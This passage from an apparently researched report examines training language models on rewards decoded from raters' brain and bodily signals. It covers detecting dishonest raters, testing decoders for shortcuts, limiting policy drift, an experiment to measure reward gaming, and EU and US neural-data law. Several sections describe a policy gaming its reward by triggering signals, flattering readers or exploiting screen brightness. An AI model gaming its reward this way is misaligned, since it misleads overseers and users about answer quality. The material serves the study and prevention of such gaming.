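The main drawback of planting errors is the time it takes. An 80% chance of detecting that a decoder's hit rate for one person has dropped from 80% to 60% requires about 36 planted errors, or 360 items if one in ten is a planted error. A person watching a simple game with a move every 1.5 seconds gets through 360 items in nine minutes, but someone reading a chatbot answer every minute needs six hours, by which time the signal may have changed again. Pooling results from many raters would reveal a general decline sooner, but not a decline specific to one person.

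Raters with an agenda can avoid detection by planted errors if they respond honestly to every test item. The test items should include subtle errors and surprising but good outputs as well as obvious errors.

### Trying to fool the decoder

The search that lets a policy exploit an encoding model can also expose the model's faults before training. In the earlier invented example, the model badly overrated one output in 1,000. If software scored 10,000 outputs, about ten overrated ones should appear at the top of the ranking, and showing people just those ten would reveal the problem. Tuckute and colleagues found a fault in their encoding model in much the same way, using a small test of rewritten sentences.

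Live decoders take more work to test because every score requires a person. A developer can still change one superficial feature at a time, such as bold type, brightness or line breaks, while keeping the words the same. Distinguishing an alarm rate of 16% from one of 21% would take about 940 readings of each version, or nearly eight hours per version at 30 seconds each. That is feasible for a handful of suspected shortcuts. The developer can then add examples of the shortcuts that worked to the decoder's training data, but the policy may find others that nobody tested.

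### Limiting how far the policy can move

The β term in RLHF and RLHB keeps K low. K measures how far training has moved the policy, and it limits how common any feature of the outputs can become. The table shows the worst case, in which all of that movement goes toward making one feature more common.

| Movement allowed (K) | Fault that starts in 0.1% of outputs | Feature that starts in 30% of outputs |
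|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 51% |
| 1 | 22% | 96% |

A fault that starts in one of every 1,000 outputs can spread to all of them once K reaches log 1,000, or about 6.9, and RLHF on long answers often exceeds that value. A tight limit on K holds back rare faults but also most improvements, and it does little against a shortcut that is already common, such as bold type.

Aouad and colleagues' formula doesn't give a safe stopping point either. With 600 comparisons, all relevant, it predicts that further movement stops helping at about 7.1, slightly beyond the 6.9 at which the rare fault can become universal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty behaved much like stopping training early. Both require knowing when true quality has peaked, so the developer still needs an independent check.

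### An experiment to measure gaming

Nobody seems to have compared these designs directly. A suitable experiment would start several copies of one language model on the same task, such as writing short explanations that contain facts an expert can check. It would have four conditions:

1. Readers' ratings supply the reward.
2. Decoded bodily signals supply the reward.
3. Ratings and signals supply it together.
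4. Signals supply it, but each is assigned to the wrong answer.

Readers in the first three conditions would all wear the sensors and give ratings, so wearing a headset couldn't explain any difference between them. The fourth condition could reuse recordings from the second, and would show how much the model changes when the reward has the usual statistics of a bodily signal but no connection to the text.

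The researchers would raise the optimisation pressure in five steps, for example by letting K reach 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and collect fresh reactions to 1,000 new answers at each step. Because training runs vary, each condition needs at least five runs, and five runs would require 25,000 readings. At 30 seconds per reading, the three conditions that need readers would take about 625 hours in total, or a little over six hours each for a hundred people.

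Experts who don't know which condition an answer came from would then grade 60 answers from each run at each step. With 300 grades per condition and step, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, as long as runs within a condition give similar results. The 6,000 grades would take 500 hours at five minutes each, so the experts would probably be the largest expense.

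If the reward and the expert grades rise together, the design is working at that level of optimization pressure. If the reward rises while the grades fall, the policy is gaming the reward, and considered ratings from a new group of readers would help show how. If the new readers also rate the answers lower, the policy has probably found a way to trigger the signal without pleasing anyone. If they rate the answers higher, the answers are misleading or flattering people, which a better decoder wouldn't fix.

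The experiment also needs a check that it can detect gaming. In one extra set of runs, the policy could change pupil size by choosing the brightness of the screen, and pupil size counted towards the reward. If training failed to find even this shortcut, a lack of gaming in the other conditions would be weak evidence that they prevent it.

### Rules on recording raters

Some of these designs may be illegal in the EU if the raters are at work. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A rater's consent is not an exception. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under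 EU AI Act*, so people who rate answers from home are probably covered.

The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, amusement and surprise, but not fatigue, which it does not count as an emotion. A company probably can't legally decode whether its raters are satisfied, but it may be able to discard recordings from tired ones. Error signals are harder to classify. If an ErrP indicates surprise, a decoder for it might be inferring one of the listed emotions, so the scientific dispute over whether ErrPs reflect error or surprise could matter in court. Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, which Encord's headset is supposed to detect. FPF says the ban seems to leave them out, while the law firm Freshfields says the Commission's guidelines include them.

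Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but counts as high-risk. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027. The law could make gaming easier, because it makes a chatbot's users easier to record than its paid raters, and a policy can tailor its answers to users much more easily than to raters. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a university could probably still run the experiment described above.

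California has gone further for employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to infer emotional states or collect neural data, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. It makes exceptions for safety and some defence and aviation work, but not for employees who consent. Even decoding fatigue from EEG could therefore violate the law, unless it counts as a safety measure. Trials like Encord's in its California warehouse could also violate it if the people wearing the headsets are employees.

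It is less clear whether the law covers freelance raters. An earlier draft expressly included independent contractors, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The final text mentions only employees, but under its definition, to employ someone is to "engage, suffer, or permit to work", which could include many freelancers.

Other state laws mainly protect consumers, so they matter more for recording users. By mid-2026, Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont had passed laws on neural data, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Delaware followed in September. According to WilmerHale's *Delaware Adds New Requirements for Sensitive Data, Third-Party Contracts* (2026), companies there will need consent to process neural data from January 2027, and the processing must be "reasonably necessary and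 proportionate" to their disclosed purposes. They can't sell the data unless the sale is strictly necessary to provide something the consumer asked for, which would make it hard for a headset maker to sell recordings to an AI developer.

Legal definitions of neural data could also influence which sensor a company picks. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, points out that Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system and that Montana's excludes pupil dilation and breathing rate. A company could avoid some of these rules by replacing EEG with a camera that measures pupil size, which is probably easier to game. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, also covers other bodily data used to infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent and warns against monitoring workers' productivity, but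 it isn't legally binding.

Offline designs depend on stored recordings, and people may not know how companies use them. In November 2026, an investigation by *Science* and the Pulitzer Center found that consumer neurotechnology companies had gathered tens of millions of hours of EEG. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that several of these companies were using the data to develop brain foundation models and had not at first made this clear in their privacy policies. Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband, trained a model on about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings before it updated its policy, according to Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026). The company had removed names and email addresses, but researchers warn that this may not be enough to protect people's privacy.

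The law firm Cooley (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would give companies 30 days to delete a person's neural data after they withdraw consent. Under such a law, a developer that kept a panel's recordings to test each new version of a decoder could lose part of its test set at any time. If most of the people who withdrew disliked the system, the remaining recordings would make it look better than it was.
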